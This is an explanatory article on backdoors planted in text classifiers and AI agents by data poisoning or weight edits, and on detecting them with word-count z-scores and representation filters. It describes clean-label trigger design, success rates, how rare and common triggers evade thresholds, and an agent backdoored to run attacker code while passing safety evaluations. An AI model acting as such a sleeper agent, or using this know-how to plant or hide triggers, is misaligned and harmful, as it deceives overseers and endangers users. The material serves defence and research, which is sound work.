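# Checking text datasets and trained language models for backdoors planted by data poisoning

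## What data poisoning does to a text model and what a developer can inspect

Data poisoning is the adding or altering of training examples so that a model trained on them misbehaves. Text models are exposed to it because few developers write their own training text. Most download labelled datasets from public hubs, scrape forums and encyclopaedias, and start from models trained by others. Anyone who can write to one of those sources has some influence over the resulting model. Sometimes the damage is obvious and the developer discards the model. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which may be a word, a phrase, a style or some other property of the text. It is harder to deal with because the model works normally on all other inputs.

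A developer who suspects a backdoor can look for it in the dataset, the trained model, or both. How well either search works depends on what the attacker changed and what the developer can access.

### A poisoned film-review classifier

A developer who wants software to sort sentences from film reviews into positive and negative might train it on SST-2, a common dataset for this task. *BITE* (Gupta, Yan and Ren, 2022), named after the attack it describes, used a version with 6,920 training sentences to measure how much a careful attacker could achieve. The attacker wants negative reviews to be classified as positive, so "positive" is the target label, the class that a backdoored classifier predicts when the trigger is present. The poisoning rate, which is the share of training examples that the attacker has added or altered, was 1%, or 69 sentences averaging about 19 words each. The researchers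 then trained BERT-Base, a small language model by present standards, on the clean and poisoned sentences together.

Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on ordinary test inputs without a trigger. Attack success rate is the share of non-target inputs (here, negative reviews) that the model assigns to the target label once the attacker has added the trigger. In these 2022 experiments, the attack success rate on SST-2 was 62.8%, or roughly 570 of the 912 negative test sentences. That figure may be somewhat too high. When human annotators compared 60 of the altered test sentences with the originals, only 78% had kept their label, and if a sentence is no longer negative, classifying it as positive does not show that the attack worked.

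BITE's trigger is a large set of ordinary words that the attacker has made more common in positive training sentences than they would otherwise be. In a run at a 5% poisoning rate, the strongest trigger words were adverbs such as "also", "perhaps" and "surprisingly". The BITE paper also tested two older attacks at a 1% poisoning rate. The attack success rate was 17.0% for the one triggered by a Biblical prose style and 30.9% for the one triggered by a rare sentence structure.

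In a dirty-label attack, the altered examples also carry a wrong label. For example, a hostile review containing the trigger is labelled "positive". A reader can notice the contradiction, and a second annotator who labels the data afresh will correct it. A clean-label attack, such as BITE, alters only examples that already belong to the target class and keeps their correct labels, so relabelling the whole dataset would change nothing. The developer sees a favourable review labelled "positive", with a few added adverbs.

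### Who can plant a backdoor

The attacker in the film-review example controls only some of the training data. They cannot choose the model or the training settings, but they can send inputs to the finished classifier like any other user. They may also see only part of the data. When Gupta and colleagues let the attacker see only the sentences they were contributing, and not the word counts of the full training set, the attack success rate on SST-2 fell from 62.8% to 32.3%. The examples such an attacker alters stay in the dataset, so a developer who has kept the dataset can examine them.

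A developer has less to inspect when the attacker controls the whole training run. The attacker could be a contractor, or a stranger who uploads a ready-made model. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes outsourcing training and data hosting as a standard way to save money. The customer receives a trained model and may never see the poisoned examples. Many customers then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller dataset of their own, but a backdoor can survive this even when none of the new data are poisoned.

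An attacker can also skip training and edit the weights, the stored numbers that determine how a model turns input into output. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) showed that changes to fewer than ten neurons could give an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) a working backdoor. Microsoft calls the technique Lazarus. One trigger was a change of date, after which the agent would download and run an attacker's code during a routine task. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that the altered agent behaved normally in standard safety evaluations and that Microsoft has not observed the technique in a real attack.

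Lazarus plants a backdoor by editing a model's weights rather than by poisoning its data, so the training dataset can be clean. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights broadly, whereas an implanted backdoor tends to involve large changes to a few weight vectors. Microsoft reported that advanced AI agents could find such anomalies when asked to look, but that reliable detection requires the original weights for comparison. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer of the security company Exabeam, objected that Microsoft had given no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs, and that catching experimental edits does not show that the method would catch an attacker who designs an attack to evade it. Both objections also apply to much of the research on backdoor detection.

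These attackers could sometimes reach a developer's files without a break-in, by offering datasets or models that the developer then builds on. Two days after the Lazarus report, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warned in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) could lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

An attacker can also break in and edit a model's stored weights. This requires write access, which a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could provide, so models a company builds in-house are exposed as well as those it downloads. On 17 November 2026, somebody published two malicious releases of Microsoft's agent-framework package on PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install software. According to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official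 Python agent framework* (2026), the package has about 192,500 downloads a month, and the added code copied credential files for several services, including Hugging Face, where developers share datasets and models. This was ordinary malware, and the security companies that caught it did not report any poisoned data or altered weights, but a stolen credential that allows uploads would let a thief replace a dataset or checkpoint under its owner's name.

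Malware of that kind is code, which a scanner can look for. Microsoft describes a poisoned model as having learned a conditional instruction to do what the attacker chose if the trigger phrase appears. This does not need any executable code in the file to work.

### Why test accuracy and reading miss it

Most developers already check their models by measuring accuracy on examples held out from training. Gupta and colleagues gave their imaginary developer a good version of this check, a clean in-house set of 872 sentences, and used it to choose which checkpoint to keep. In their 2022 results, clean accuracy on SST-2 was 91.8% with the backdoor and 91.3% without it. The half-point in the backdoored model's favour is noise (the clean model's figure varied by 0.9 points either way). Their other three datasets gave the same picture:

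| Task | Clean accuracy without backdoor | Clean accuracy with backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 91.3% | 91.8% |
| Hate speech | 91.4% | 91.5% |
| Emotion in tweets | 80.1% | 80.6% |
| Type of question | 96.9% | 96.7% |

A backdoor can lower measured accuracy only on test inputs that activate it. If one sentence in a test set of 1,821 did so, accuracy would fall by at most about 0.05 percentage points, too little to notice. The classifier also still learns to sort reviews correctly from the 99% of training examples that the attacker left alone. BITE's trigger words include ones like "also" that turn up in ordinary reviews, but accuracy held up, presumably because one trigger word shifts the prediction much less than several together. Cheng and colleagues noted in 2023 that good accuracy on clean held-out samples makes users less suspicious. The 2026 Lazarus result extends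 the problem from small classifiers to agents and from accuracy tests to safety evaluations.

The other usual check is to read some of the data. Gupta and colleagues measured how well people spot poisoned sentences this way, using a "suspicion score". For each attack, they mixed 50 poisoned training sentences with 150 clean ones and asked five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to mark each sentence as human-written or machine-edited. The workers saw the sentences in batches of twelve, three of them poisoned. The researchers gave them five genuine review sentences as examples, but no edited ones, and told them that edited text is usually less natural, fluent and coherent. The five workers' votes decided how each sentence was labeled.

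The score is the macro F1 of those verdicts. F1 combines precision (the share of sentences marked as edited that were edited) with recall (the share of edited sentences that the workers caught). Macro F1 averages the F1 for edited sentences with the F1 for human-written ones. A lower score means a stealthier attack. BITE scored 0.61, the Biblical style 0.57 and the rare sentence structure 0.71. A worker who marked a random quarter of the sentences as edited would score about 0.50.

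What does 0.61 look like in practice? Many combinations of hits and false alarms give a score near it. One of them is a panel that catches 20 of the 50 poisoned sentences and wrongly accuses 30 of the 150 clean ones, which works out at 0.60. Now give that panel the whole SST-2 training set at a 1% poisoning rate. It would catch about 28 of the 69 poisoned sentences and accuse about 1,370 innocent ones, so that only one flagged sentence in fifty would be poisoned. The test was also kind to the readers in one respect, because they knew that somebody had edited some of the sentences. (They were paid crowd workers, though, and a developer who knows the data well might do better.)

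Nor does anyone read the whole set. If the poisoning rate is *p* and a developer reads *n* examples picked at random, the chance that at least one of them is poisoned is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1% of a dataset is poisoned, a random sample of 100 examples has a 63% chance of containing at least one poisoned example. A sample of about 300, which a person could read in an afternoon, has a 95% chance. But the reader must still recognise the poisoned sentence. Someone who spots 40% of poisoned sentences, as the panel above did, has a 33% chance of spotting at least one in a random sample of 100.

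Checking a random sample by hand is impractical for the large amounts of text used to train large language models. If 250 out of 100 million documents are poisoned, a developer who reads 1,000 has about a 0.25% chance of coming across a poisoned one. For an even chance, they would have to read about 277,000, which would take more than two years of full-time work at a minute per document.

### Two further checks, and the access each one needs

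Gupta and colleagues wrote in the limitations section of their 2022 paper that they defined stealth from the point of view of a general developer, who reads some of the training and test data. They acknowledged that their attack "may not be stealthy" to some "advanced model developers", who may inspect the distribution of words in the dataset or run backdoor detection methods on the trained model.

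The researchers conceded this point but did not establish it. They tried a filter based on word counts, which weakened the attack without stopping it, and left detection on the trained model to future work. There are still good reasons to expect some help from both checks. An attacker who ties words to a label has to change the counts of those words, even if each sentence reads well, and a computer can count every word in the dataset while a person can only read a sample. A detector on the trained model looks for the behaviour that the poisoned examples produced, so it does not need to find the examples themselves.

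Which of the two a developer can run is a question of access.

| What the developer has | Inspect word distributions | Run backdoor detection |
|---|---|---|
| The training data only | Yes | No |
| The weights only | No | Yes |
| The training data and the weights | Yes | Yes |
| An API only | No | Only with methods that need nothing but the model's answers |

A developer who trains a classifier from scratch has both the data and the weights, and can count words in the data before training. One who downloads a finished model usually has only the weights. A developer who fine-tunes a downloaded model can inspect the new dataset but not the text that trained the original model, so word counts won't reveal a backdoor planted at that earlier stage.

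Customers can inspect a model least when they reach it only through an API, a connection that sends their inputs to a model on someone else's computers and returns its answers. The backdoor scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026 needs the model files, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), so it cannot check a model whose owner keeps those files private. Customers who fine-tune such a model through the provider's service can still count the words in the examples they upload, but they can learn about the underlying model only from its answers and what the provider tells them.

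## Testing each word for an unusual link to a label

A developer with a labelled dataset can count how often each word appears under each label. If slightly more than half of the sentences in a set of film reviews are positive, then slightly more than half of the sentences containing a neutral word should be positive too. An attacker who plants the word in extra positive sentences raises that share. The test measures how far each word's share is from the share in the whole dataset, and how likely a difference that large would be by chance.

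The procedure needs no clean dataset for comparison:

1. Count the examples that contain each word. A word that occurs twice in one example counts once.
2. Count how many of those examples carry each label.
3. Compute the word's z-score for each label, using the formula below.
4. Rank the words by z-score, separately for each label.
5. Read the examples that contain the top-ranked words.

The first four steps take a computer a few seconds on a dataset the size of SST-2. The fifth takes a person's time.

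### Deriving the z-score

Suppose *f* examples contain a word and *k* of them have the label of interest. The label's share of the examples containing the word is *p̂* = *k*/*f*, and its share of the whole dataset is *p*₀.

If the word has no link to the label, the *f* examples behave like *f* random draws from the dataset, each with probability *p*₀ of carrying the label. The count *k* then follows a binomial distribution with mean *fp*₀ and variance *fp*₀(1 − *p*₀). Dividing by *f* gives *p̂* a mean of *p*₀ and a variance of *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*f*. The square root of that variance is the standard error, the typical distance by which chance alone moves *p̂* away from *p*₀. The z-score is the distance that the developer observes, measured in standard errors:

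*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*f*)

If words were ranked by *p̂* alone, a word that appears in only one sentence, which happens to be positive, would go to the top with a share of 100%. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Competency Problems* that earlier studies had ranked words more or less this way and then needed arbitrary cut-offs to remove the rare ones. The standard error in the formula keeps rare words from the top instead, because it is large when *f* is small.

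Gardner and colleagues wanted to know when a dataset lets a model score well without understanding language; they were not looking for attackers. They defined a "competency problem" as a task in which no single feature, such as one word, gives any information about the label. Film reviews do not fit this definition, because a review that contains "amazing" is more likely than not to be positive. But a competent reader knows that the word can also appear in a negation or a sarcastic remark, and does not judge the review by that word alone.

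Their paper models the bias as rejection. A collector draws a sentence from an unbiased source and, if it pairs "amazing" with a negative label, discards it with probability *r* and draws again. The word's share of positive labels then approaches 1/(2 − *r*) instead of one half, which is two thirds when *r* = 0.5. Collecting more data in the same way does not correct the share but shrinks its standard error, so the z-score grows with the square root of *f*. In a balanced dataset, a word whose sentences are 55% positive has a z-score of 1 if it appears in 100 sentences and 10 if it appears in 10,000.

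Models learn these links, and an attacker who plants a trigger word relies on this. Gardner and colleagues gave a trained model single-word inputs and compared, for each label, the 50 words with the highest z-scores and the 50 with the lowest. On SNLI, a large dataset described below, the high-scoring words raised the predicted probability of their label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the low-scoring words did. On a dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference was only 2 points.

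In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) turned the statistic into a filter for removing accidental biases. They applied it to single words, pairs of words, sentence length and other properties, since the formula works for anything a program can count. Both papers set *p*₀ to an even split between the labels. Gupta and colleagues, who brought the z-score to data poisoning, used the label's actual share of the dataset instead. This is the better choice for a developer, because if 90% of a dataset carried one label, comparing against an even split would make almost every common word look suspicious.

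### Worked scores for SST-2

The corpus behind SST-2 has 3,610 positive, 3,310 negative and 1,624 neutral training sentences, according to the linguist Christopher Potts. The two-label version omits the neutral sentences, leaving 6,920, so *p*₀ for the positive label is 3,610/6,920, or 0.5217.

Suppose an attacker puts a word that the dataset did not previously contain into 69 positive sentences, which is a poisoning rate of 1%. Every sentence containing the word is positive, so *p̂* is 1 and the distance from *p*₀ is 0.478. The standard error is 0.4995/√69, or 0.0601. The z-score is 0.478/0.0601, which is 7.95. The same calculation gives very different results for a word that was already common:

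| Word | Sentences containing it | Positive | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New word in 181 positive sentences | 181 | 181 | 12.9 |
| New word in 69 positive sentences | 69 | 69 | 7.95 |
| Common word before poisoning | 1,000 | 522 | 0.0 |
| Common word after 35 more positive sentences | 1,035 | 557 | 1.1 |
| Common word after 69 more positive sentences | 1,069 | 591 | 2.0 |

In the last row, the attacker puts the common word into all 69 poisoned sentences, and it still scores only 2.0 because the thousand clean sentences dilute the poisoned ones. A new word needs 10 positive sentences to reach a score of 3, while this common word needs 104 additional ones. The test is therefore much better at finding rare triggers than common ones.

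### Choosing a threshold

A developer has to decide how high a score must be before anyone reads the sentences behind it. If a word has no link to the label, its z-score roughly follows a normal distribution, and the chance that it exceeds 3 is about 0.135%. This is small for one word, but a dataset has thousands. Among 10,000 words with no link to the label, about 13 will exceed 3 by chance. A developer who checks both labels of a two-label dataset should expect about 27, because a word that leans away from one label leans towards the other. (Real vocabularies produce fewer, since most of their words are too rare to score so high.)

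The standard remedy for running many tests at once is a Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. Keeping the chance of any false alarm among 10,000 words at 5% means allowing each word a 0.0005% risk, which raises the threshold to about 4.4. In 2021, Gardner and colleagues allowed only a 1% risk across the 28,000 words in SNLI, which gives a threshold of about 5.0.

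Any threshold also sets a minimum number of examples. A word in *f* SST-2 sentences can score at most 0.958√*f* for the positive label, reached when all *f* are positive, so a word in fewer than 10 sentences cannot reach a threshold of 3.

The z-statistic depends on having many examples, as Gardner and colleagues noted, so the normal approximation fails when a word or a label is rare. If a label covers 1% of a dataset and a word occurs only once, under that label, the formula gives a z-score of 9.95. This looks like overwhelming evidence, but chance would produce it for one in every hundred words that occur once. For rare labels, a developer should compute the exact binomial probability, which any statistics package provides, or ignore words below some minimum count.

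DeBITE, a defence by Gupta and colleagues, gives each word the highest of its z-scores across all labels and deletes every word scoring above 3 from the training text. They chose this threshold based on how much clean accuracy they were willing to lose. A developer who only wants a list of words to check by hand can also use a low threshold, since a chance false alarm adds only a few minutes of reading, whereas each false alarm in an automatic filter deletes training data.

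### Honest words with high scores

A Bonferroni correction guards against links that arise by chance, but not against real, innocent links, which are common in sentiment datasets. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller, 2024) gives word counts for a poisoned copy of SST-2. The word "powerful", which was not a trigger, appeared 36 times in positive sentences and never in negative ones, for a z-score of 5.7. "Wonderful" appeared 25 times in positive sentences and once in a negative one, for a z-score of 4.5. Both scores exceed the corrected threshold of 4.4 because reviewers use these words for praise.

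Scores run far higher in large datasets. SNLI has about 549,000 pairs of sentences, each with one of three labels for how the second sentence relates to the first: it follows from it (entailment), it conflicts with it (contradiction), or neither. Wu and colleagues found these z-scores for words in the second sentence:

| Word | Associated label | z-score |
|---|---|---|
| outside | Entailment | 102.2 |
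| sleeping | Contradiction | 92.9 |
| nobody | Contradiction | 68.4 |
| his | Neutral | 56.8 |
| tall | Neutral | 52.7 |

These words come from the habits of the people who wrote the second sentences, not from an attacker. For example, a person who needs a quick contradiction of almost any scene can write that everyone in it is asleep. By comparison, a new word planted in 1% of SNLI's examples, all with the same label, would score about 105, putting it at the top of the ranking but only just above "outside".

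Deleting everything that scores high is also unsafe. Wu and colleagues treated the 20 highest-scoring features for each label as biased, rather than using a fixed cut-off, and their filter updated that list as it worked through the data. On the original SNLI training set, the filter kept about 127,000 of the 549,000 examples, and accuracy on the ordinary test set fell from 90.5% to 84.9%. They accepted this loss to remove biases that nobody had planted, but a developer using the filter to look for a backdoor would discard more than three quarters of the dataset, nearly all of it clean.

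A high score is therefore a reason to look at a word, not proof that anyone planted it. Reading the sentences that contain the word often shows whether it was planted. Near the top of a list for positive reviews, a word with no obvious connection to praise is more suspicious than "powerful". In one of Raghuram and colleagues' experiments, the trigger was the one-word sentence "Seriously.", placed after the end of the review. A reader might not notice anything odd in one such review, but searching for every sentence containing the word would turn up well over a hundred positive reviews that end the same way.

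### A cut-off of 3 and a cut-off of 18

He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, used the same z-score formula to filter poisoned examples, but with a cut-off of "18 standard deviations". This figure is on a different scale from DeBITE's cut-off of 3, so the two can't be compared directly.

DeBITE's threshold of 3 is a z-score, so it counts standard errors for one word. He and colleagues compute a z-score for every word and describe the extreme outliers as lying 18 standard deviations or more from the mean of those scores. On this reading, a word is suspicious if its z-score exceeds the vocabulary's average by at least 18 times the standard deviation of the scores.

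The standard deviation of the z-scores depends on the dataset. If no word were linked to the label, it would be about 1, and a cut-off of 18 standard deviations would be a z-score of about 18. Words with a real link to the label, such as "powerful", increase the standard deviation. If it were 1.5, the cut-off would be a z-score of about 27. So He and colleagues' rule is stricter than the other by a factor of at least six, and probably more.

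| Cut-off | Equivalent z-score | Sentences a new word needs in SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues: z-score of 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Bonferroni, 10,000 words, 5% risk | 4.4 | 22 |
| Gardner and colleagues: Bonferroni, 28,000 words, 1% risk | 5.0 | 27 |
| He and colleagues: 18 standard deviations | 18 or more | 354 or more |

The last column assumes the 6,920-sentence version of SST-2 and a word that appears only in positive sentences. A rule that requires 354 such sentences would miss both new words in the examples above. The rule suited the data that He and colleagues were filtering. Their version of SST-2 had 67,349 training examples, and in their main experiments they poisoned 20% of them, about 13,500. If the labels were evenly split, a new word that appeared in all the poisoned examples would score about 116.

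The two sizes of SST-2 come from different ways of counting. According to Hugging Face, the corpus has 6,920 labels for whole sentences and 76,961 when labelled phrases within them are included. The larger training set presumably includes these phrases. Anyone who borrows a threshold from a paper has to check which version the paper used.

He and colleagues tested their cut-off of 18 by varying it on two datasets that they had poisoned with a rare sentence structure. Above 18, the share of clean examples removed and the share of poisoned examples kept both stopped changing. This supports using 18 for large, heavily poisoned datasets, but gives no reason to prefer it for small, lightly poisoned ones.

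### Confirming a suspect word on the trained model

Reading is slow, and people may disagree about whether a word looks out of place. A developer who has trained a model on the suspect data can instead add the word to sentences with another label and check whether the model's answer changes. Raghuram and colleagues built this into a two-stage test in 2024 and tried it on FLAN-T5-small, an 80-million-parameter language model that they had fine-tuned to classify reviews as positive or not.

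The test starts by ranking words, using a log-likelihood ratio in place of the z-score. For a word *w* and a suspected target label,

LLR(*w*) = log [ *P*(*w* | target label) / *P*(*w* | other labels) ]

Here *P*(*w* | target label) is the word's share of all words in examples with the target label, after the developer removes stop-words (very common words such as "and" and "at"). A large positive value means the word is frequent under the target label and rare elsewhere.

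The developer then takes a short list from the top of the ranking, perhaps 100 words, inserts each word into the training examples with other labels, and measures the attack success rate on those examples. If the rate is high for a word, the developer infers that the model has a backdoor and that the word is its trigger or part of it. Since the developer doesn't know the target label in advance, they repeat the test for every label.

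In the main experiment, the attacker had added "Seriously." to 181 positive reviews. Raghuram and colleagues call this 5% poisoning because they count only the positive class. As a share of all training examples, the poisoning rate was 2.6%. These were the ten words with the highest ratios, with z-scores worked out from the published counts:

| Word | Positive count | Negative count | LLR | z-score | Attack success rate |
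|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seriously | 185 | 11 | 2.71 | 11.8 | 90.9% |
| powerful | 36 | 0 | 2.34 | 5.7 | 54.2% |
| portrait | 35 | 2 | 2.31 | 5.2 | 1.3% |
| solid | 33 | 0 | 2.25 | 5.5 | 39.6% |
| beautifully | 37 | 4 | 2.11 | 4.9 | 36.3% |
| touching | 27 | 1 | 2.05 | 4.7 | 14.7% |
| terrific | 26 | 2 | 2.01 | 4.3 | 47.0% |
| wonderful | 25 | 1 | 1.97 | 4.5 | 19.4% |
| remarkable | 24 | 2 | 1.93 | 4.1 | 6.0% |
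| hilarious | 24 | 3 | 1.93 | 3.8 | 46.2% |

The true trigger came first on every measure. Its lead in the log-likelihood ratio, 2.71 against 2.34, is narrower than its lead in the z-score and depends on a small constant that Raghuram and colleagues use to avoid dividing by zero. "Powerful" never appears in a negative review, so its ratio would otherwise be infinite. Their published figures fit a rule that treats every word as appearing at least about three times in the negative reviews. Without that minimum, "powerful" and "solid" would both outrank the trigger. The z-score needs no such adjustment, because it accounts for 196 occurrences being better evidence than 36.

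The last column separates "seriously" from "portrait", which had a high ratio but almost no effect on the model. It is less useful for words of praise, because adding "powerful" to negative reviews changed the model's answer more than half the time, even though no one had planted it. A developer therefore has to ask whether a word's ordinary meaning could explain its effect. A developer who did the fine-tuning will still have the original model and can test the word on that too. In the original model, adding "Seriously." changed the answer to positive for only 11.5% of the negative training reviews.

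Raghuram and colleagues report that the trigger's ratio was statistically significant at all three of the poisoning rates that they tried:

| Poisoned share of positive reviews | Share of all training examples | LLR of "seriously" significant? | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | Yes | 10.0% |
| 3% | 1.6% | Yes | 49.9% |
| 5% | 2.6% | Yes | 90.9% |

A word counts as "significant" here if its ratio is more than two standard deviations from the mean for all words. This is a weak standard, because if the ratios were normally distributed, about 230 words in 10,000 would lie that far above the mean. The insertion step therefore has to separate triggers from the other flagged words, which is harder at lower poisoning rates because the trigger changes the model's answer less often. At 3%, the trigger's success rate was below the 54% that "powerful" reached in the more heavily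 poisoned model. If the insertion step fails to confirm a flagged word, that is somewhat reassuring when the attack relies on one word, since a trigger that rarely changes the answer is weak. It is less reassuring about a backdoor that needs several words at once.

Dirty-label attacks create a weaker link between the trigger and the label because they need fewer poisoned examples. Adding "Seriously." to only 17 negative reviews and relabelling them as positive gave an attack success rate above 95%. Raghuram and colleagues found the trigger ranked 639th from the negative end, rising to 149th with about 33 poisoned reviews. The word would fall at the negative end if they sorted the reviews by their original labels, but a defender sees only the changed labels, under which it would lean positive. The earlier counts imply that "seriously" appeared about 15 times in unpoisoned reviews, 11 of them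 negative. On that basis, its z-score under the changed labels would be about 1.5 with 17 poisoned reviews and 3.4 with 33. A developer with a cut-off of 3 would therefore have missed the 17-review attack. Raghuram and colleagues recommend a looser cut-off for such attacks, which means testing more words on the model, and suggest the same when an attacker spreads the poison over several synonyms.

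Triggers can also be phrases. In another experiment by Raghuram and colleagues, the trigger was "tell me seriously" at the end of the review. On SST-2, the full phrase had an attack success rate of 99.2%, but "seriously" alone had a rate of only 20.9%, lower than several non-trigger words in the table above, so a developer who tested only single words would probably dismiss it. When they moved the full phrase to a random place in the review, its success rate fell to 35.2%, so it is worth inserting each candidate in more than one position.

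To look for phrases, Raghuram and colleagues propose computing the same ratio for every run of two or three words and inserting the highest-ranked ones into the model's inputs. They call this straightforward, though their published tests of the defence used single-word triggers. They also suggest trying pairs and triples of words from the short list. Testing 100 single words on SST-2's 3,310 negative reviews takes 331,000 predictions, but testing every pair takes about 16 million and every triple about 535 million, even with only one word order for each. Ranking whole phrases avoids most of these predictions, but the developer must count the phrases before removing stop-words. Standard stop-word lists include "me", so removing stop-words first would keep "tell me seriously" out of the ranking.

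## How much poison word counts find, compared with other data filters

A developer who ranks the words in a large dataset may not have time to read every sentence that contains a high-scoring word. A filter instead deletes every example with a suspicious feature, and the developer trains on the rest. A filter's false acceptance rate is the share of poisoned examples it lets through, and its false rejection rate is the share of clean examples it removes. Both rates are needed to judge a filter, since one that deleted the whole dataset would have a false acceptance rate of zero.

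### Filtering on words and on sentence structure

In 2023, He and colleagues measured both rates on the larger version of SST-2 and on three other datasets. OLID has 11,916 tweets labelled as offensive or not, AG News has 108,000 news items in four topics, and QNLI has 100,000 question-sentence pairs labelled by whether the sentence answers the question. They poisoned 20% of each dataset with one of three dirty-label attacks and trained BERT-Base on the result. The triggers were a few rare letter strings, one fixed sentence, and a rare sentence structure.

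Their first filter, Z-TOKEN, uses the cut-off of 18 standard deviations. It deletes each example that contains a word beyond the cut-off and has the label linked to that word.

Z-TREE applies the same test to grammar. A parser, a program that works out grammatical structure, turns each sentence into a tree that branches into phrases and then into parts of speech. One path down the tree might run from the sentence to a noun phrase, then an adjective phrase, then an adverb. Z-TREE counts these paths as if they were words. Z-SEQ runs Z-TREE first, then Z-TOKEN on the remaining data.

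Each cell below gives the share of poison that the filter missed, followed by the share of clean examples that it removed.

| Dataset | Trigger | Z-TOKEN | Z-TREE | Z-SEQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Rare words | 0.0% / 0.0% | 67.4% / 16.7% | 0.0% / 16.7% |
| SST-2 | Fixed sentence | 0.0% / 24.6% | 0.5% / 23.6% | 0.0% / 25.3% |
| SST-2 | Rare structure | 1.2% / 26.5% | 0.5% / 25.0% | 0.5% / 26.5% |
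| OLID | Rare words | 0.0% / 0.0% | 84.0% / 15.4% | 0.0% / 15.5% |
| OLID | Fixed sentence | 0.0% / 3.9% | 11.9% / 29.1% | 0.0% / 29.1% |
| OLID | Rare structure | 1.2% / 1.1% | 3.9% / 24.1% | 1.2% / 24.1% |
| AG News | Rare words | 0.0% / 3.6% | 62.9% / 37.6% | 0.0% / 37.6% |
| AG News | Fixed sentence | 0.0% / 5.5% | 13.6% / 16.6% | 0.0% / 16.6% |
| AG News | Rare structure | 25.9% / 12.1% | 8.0% / 7.3% | 7.2% / 32.1% |
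| QNLI | Rare words | 0.0% / 0.0% | 49.4% / 22.4% | 0.0% / 22.4% |
| QNLI | Fixed sentence | 0.0% / 0.3% | 9.2% / 3.2% | 0.0% / 3.5% |
| QNLI | Rare structure | 0.5% / 2.9% | 10.6% / 10.0% | 0.5% / 10.2% |

Z-TOKEN found all the poisoned examples with inserted words or sentences. When the trigger was a fixed sentence, it removed far more clean data from SST-2 than from the other three datasets, probably because of the sentence's wording. The SST-2 trigger was "I watched this movie", and a filter that deletes every negative review containing "movie" will delete many clean reviews. The trigger in the other datasets was a proverb whose words are less common.

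On three datasets, Z-TOKEN caught nearly all the examples poisoned with a rare sentence structure, even though this attack has no trigger word. Both poisoned reviews that He and colleagues give as examples open with "when" or "if", so the attack presumably made such words much more common under the target label. Clean reviews contain them too, which would explain why the filter removed 26.5% of the clean SST-2 examples.

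These losses did little harm to the trained models. Z-SEQ kept about 65% of the training data, compared with 80% for a perfect filter, and clean accuracy fell by less than 0.2 points on average. A developer with only a few thousand examples might lose more accuracy.

In further tests in 2023, Z-TOKEN brought the attack success rate below 10% on SST-2 and QNLI whether the trigger words were rare, fairly common or very common. (The column headings in the results table appear to be swapped.) With thousands of poisoned examples, even a common word becomes visibly skewed towards one label, but it would not at a 1% poisoning rate. Counting pairs of words worked much less well than counting single words. On SST-2, the rare-word attack still succeeded 100% of the time with pairs, compared with 9.4% with single words, probably because a word inserted at random has different neighbours each time.

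### How the other filters work

Most other filters use a trained model's hidden representations, which are the lists of numbers the model computes from an input before producing its answer. The developer trains a model on the suspect data, then looks for examples with unusual representations.

The 2018 spectral signatures method finds the direction in which the representations vary most and removes the examples furthest along it, because poisoned examples should lie there. Chen and Dai (2020) pointed out in *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* that the method needs to know the target label and the share of poisoned examples in advance.

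Activation clustering, also from 2018, is based on the idea that a model gives clean and poisoned examples the same label for different reasons. For example, the model labels a genuine sports story "sports" because of its subject, but gives a poisoned story that label because of its trigger. The filter groups the model's representations of examples that share a label, then discards the group that looks poisoned, typically the smaller one.

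ONION, from 2021, deletes words instead of whole examples. It uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. If removing one word makes a sentence much more predictable, ONION deletes that word as a suspected insertion. This requires a separate language model but no model trained on the suspect data.

DAN measures how far an input's representation lies from those of clean examples. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Expose Backdoors on the Way*, built it to check inputs to a finished model, so using it to clean training data is an adaptation. It needs a set of examples known to be clean. For each layer *i* of the model, the developer computes the average clean representation *c*ᵢⱼ for each label *j*, and a covariance matrix Σᵢ describing how clean representations vary. The distance of an input *x* with representation *f*ᵢ(*x*) is

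*M*ᵢ(*x*) = min over *j* of (*f*ᵢ(*x*) − *c*ᵢⱼ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (*f*ᵢ(*x*) − *c*ᵢⱼ)

At each layer, DAN measures an input's distance from clean examples, giving more weight to directions in which clean examples rarely vary. It subtracts the layer's average distance for clean examples, divides by the standard deviation, and takes the highest result from any layer as the input's score. It checks every layer because different attacks show up in different layers.

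CUBE (2022) resembles activation clustering. According to *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026), CUBE learns representations of the training data, clusters them, and filters out small, tight clusters, which poisoned examples tend to form because they share a trigger.

Chen and Dai's own method, backdoor keyword identification, returns to words but asks how much each one affects the model. They designed it for LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text word by word. Each word gets a score for how much it changes the network's internal state when the network reads it, plus how much the final state changes if the word is missing. The five highest-scoring words in each example become its keywords. The method then ranks every combination of keyword and label by

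*g* = *f̄* × log₁₀ *n* × log₁₀(*s*/*n*)

where *f̄* is the keyword's average score, *n* is the number of examples that produced it, and *s* is the square of one tenth of the dataset's size. The two logarithms penalise keywords that are very rare or very common. Finally, the method deletes every example that has the top-ranked word among its keywords.

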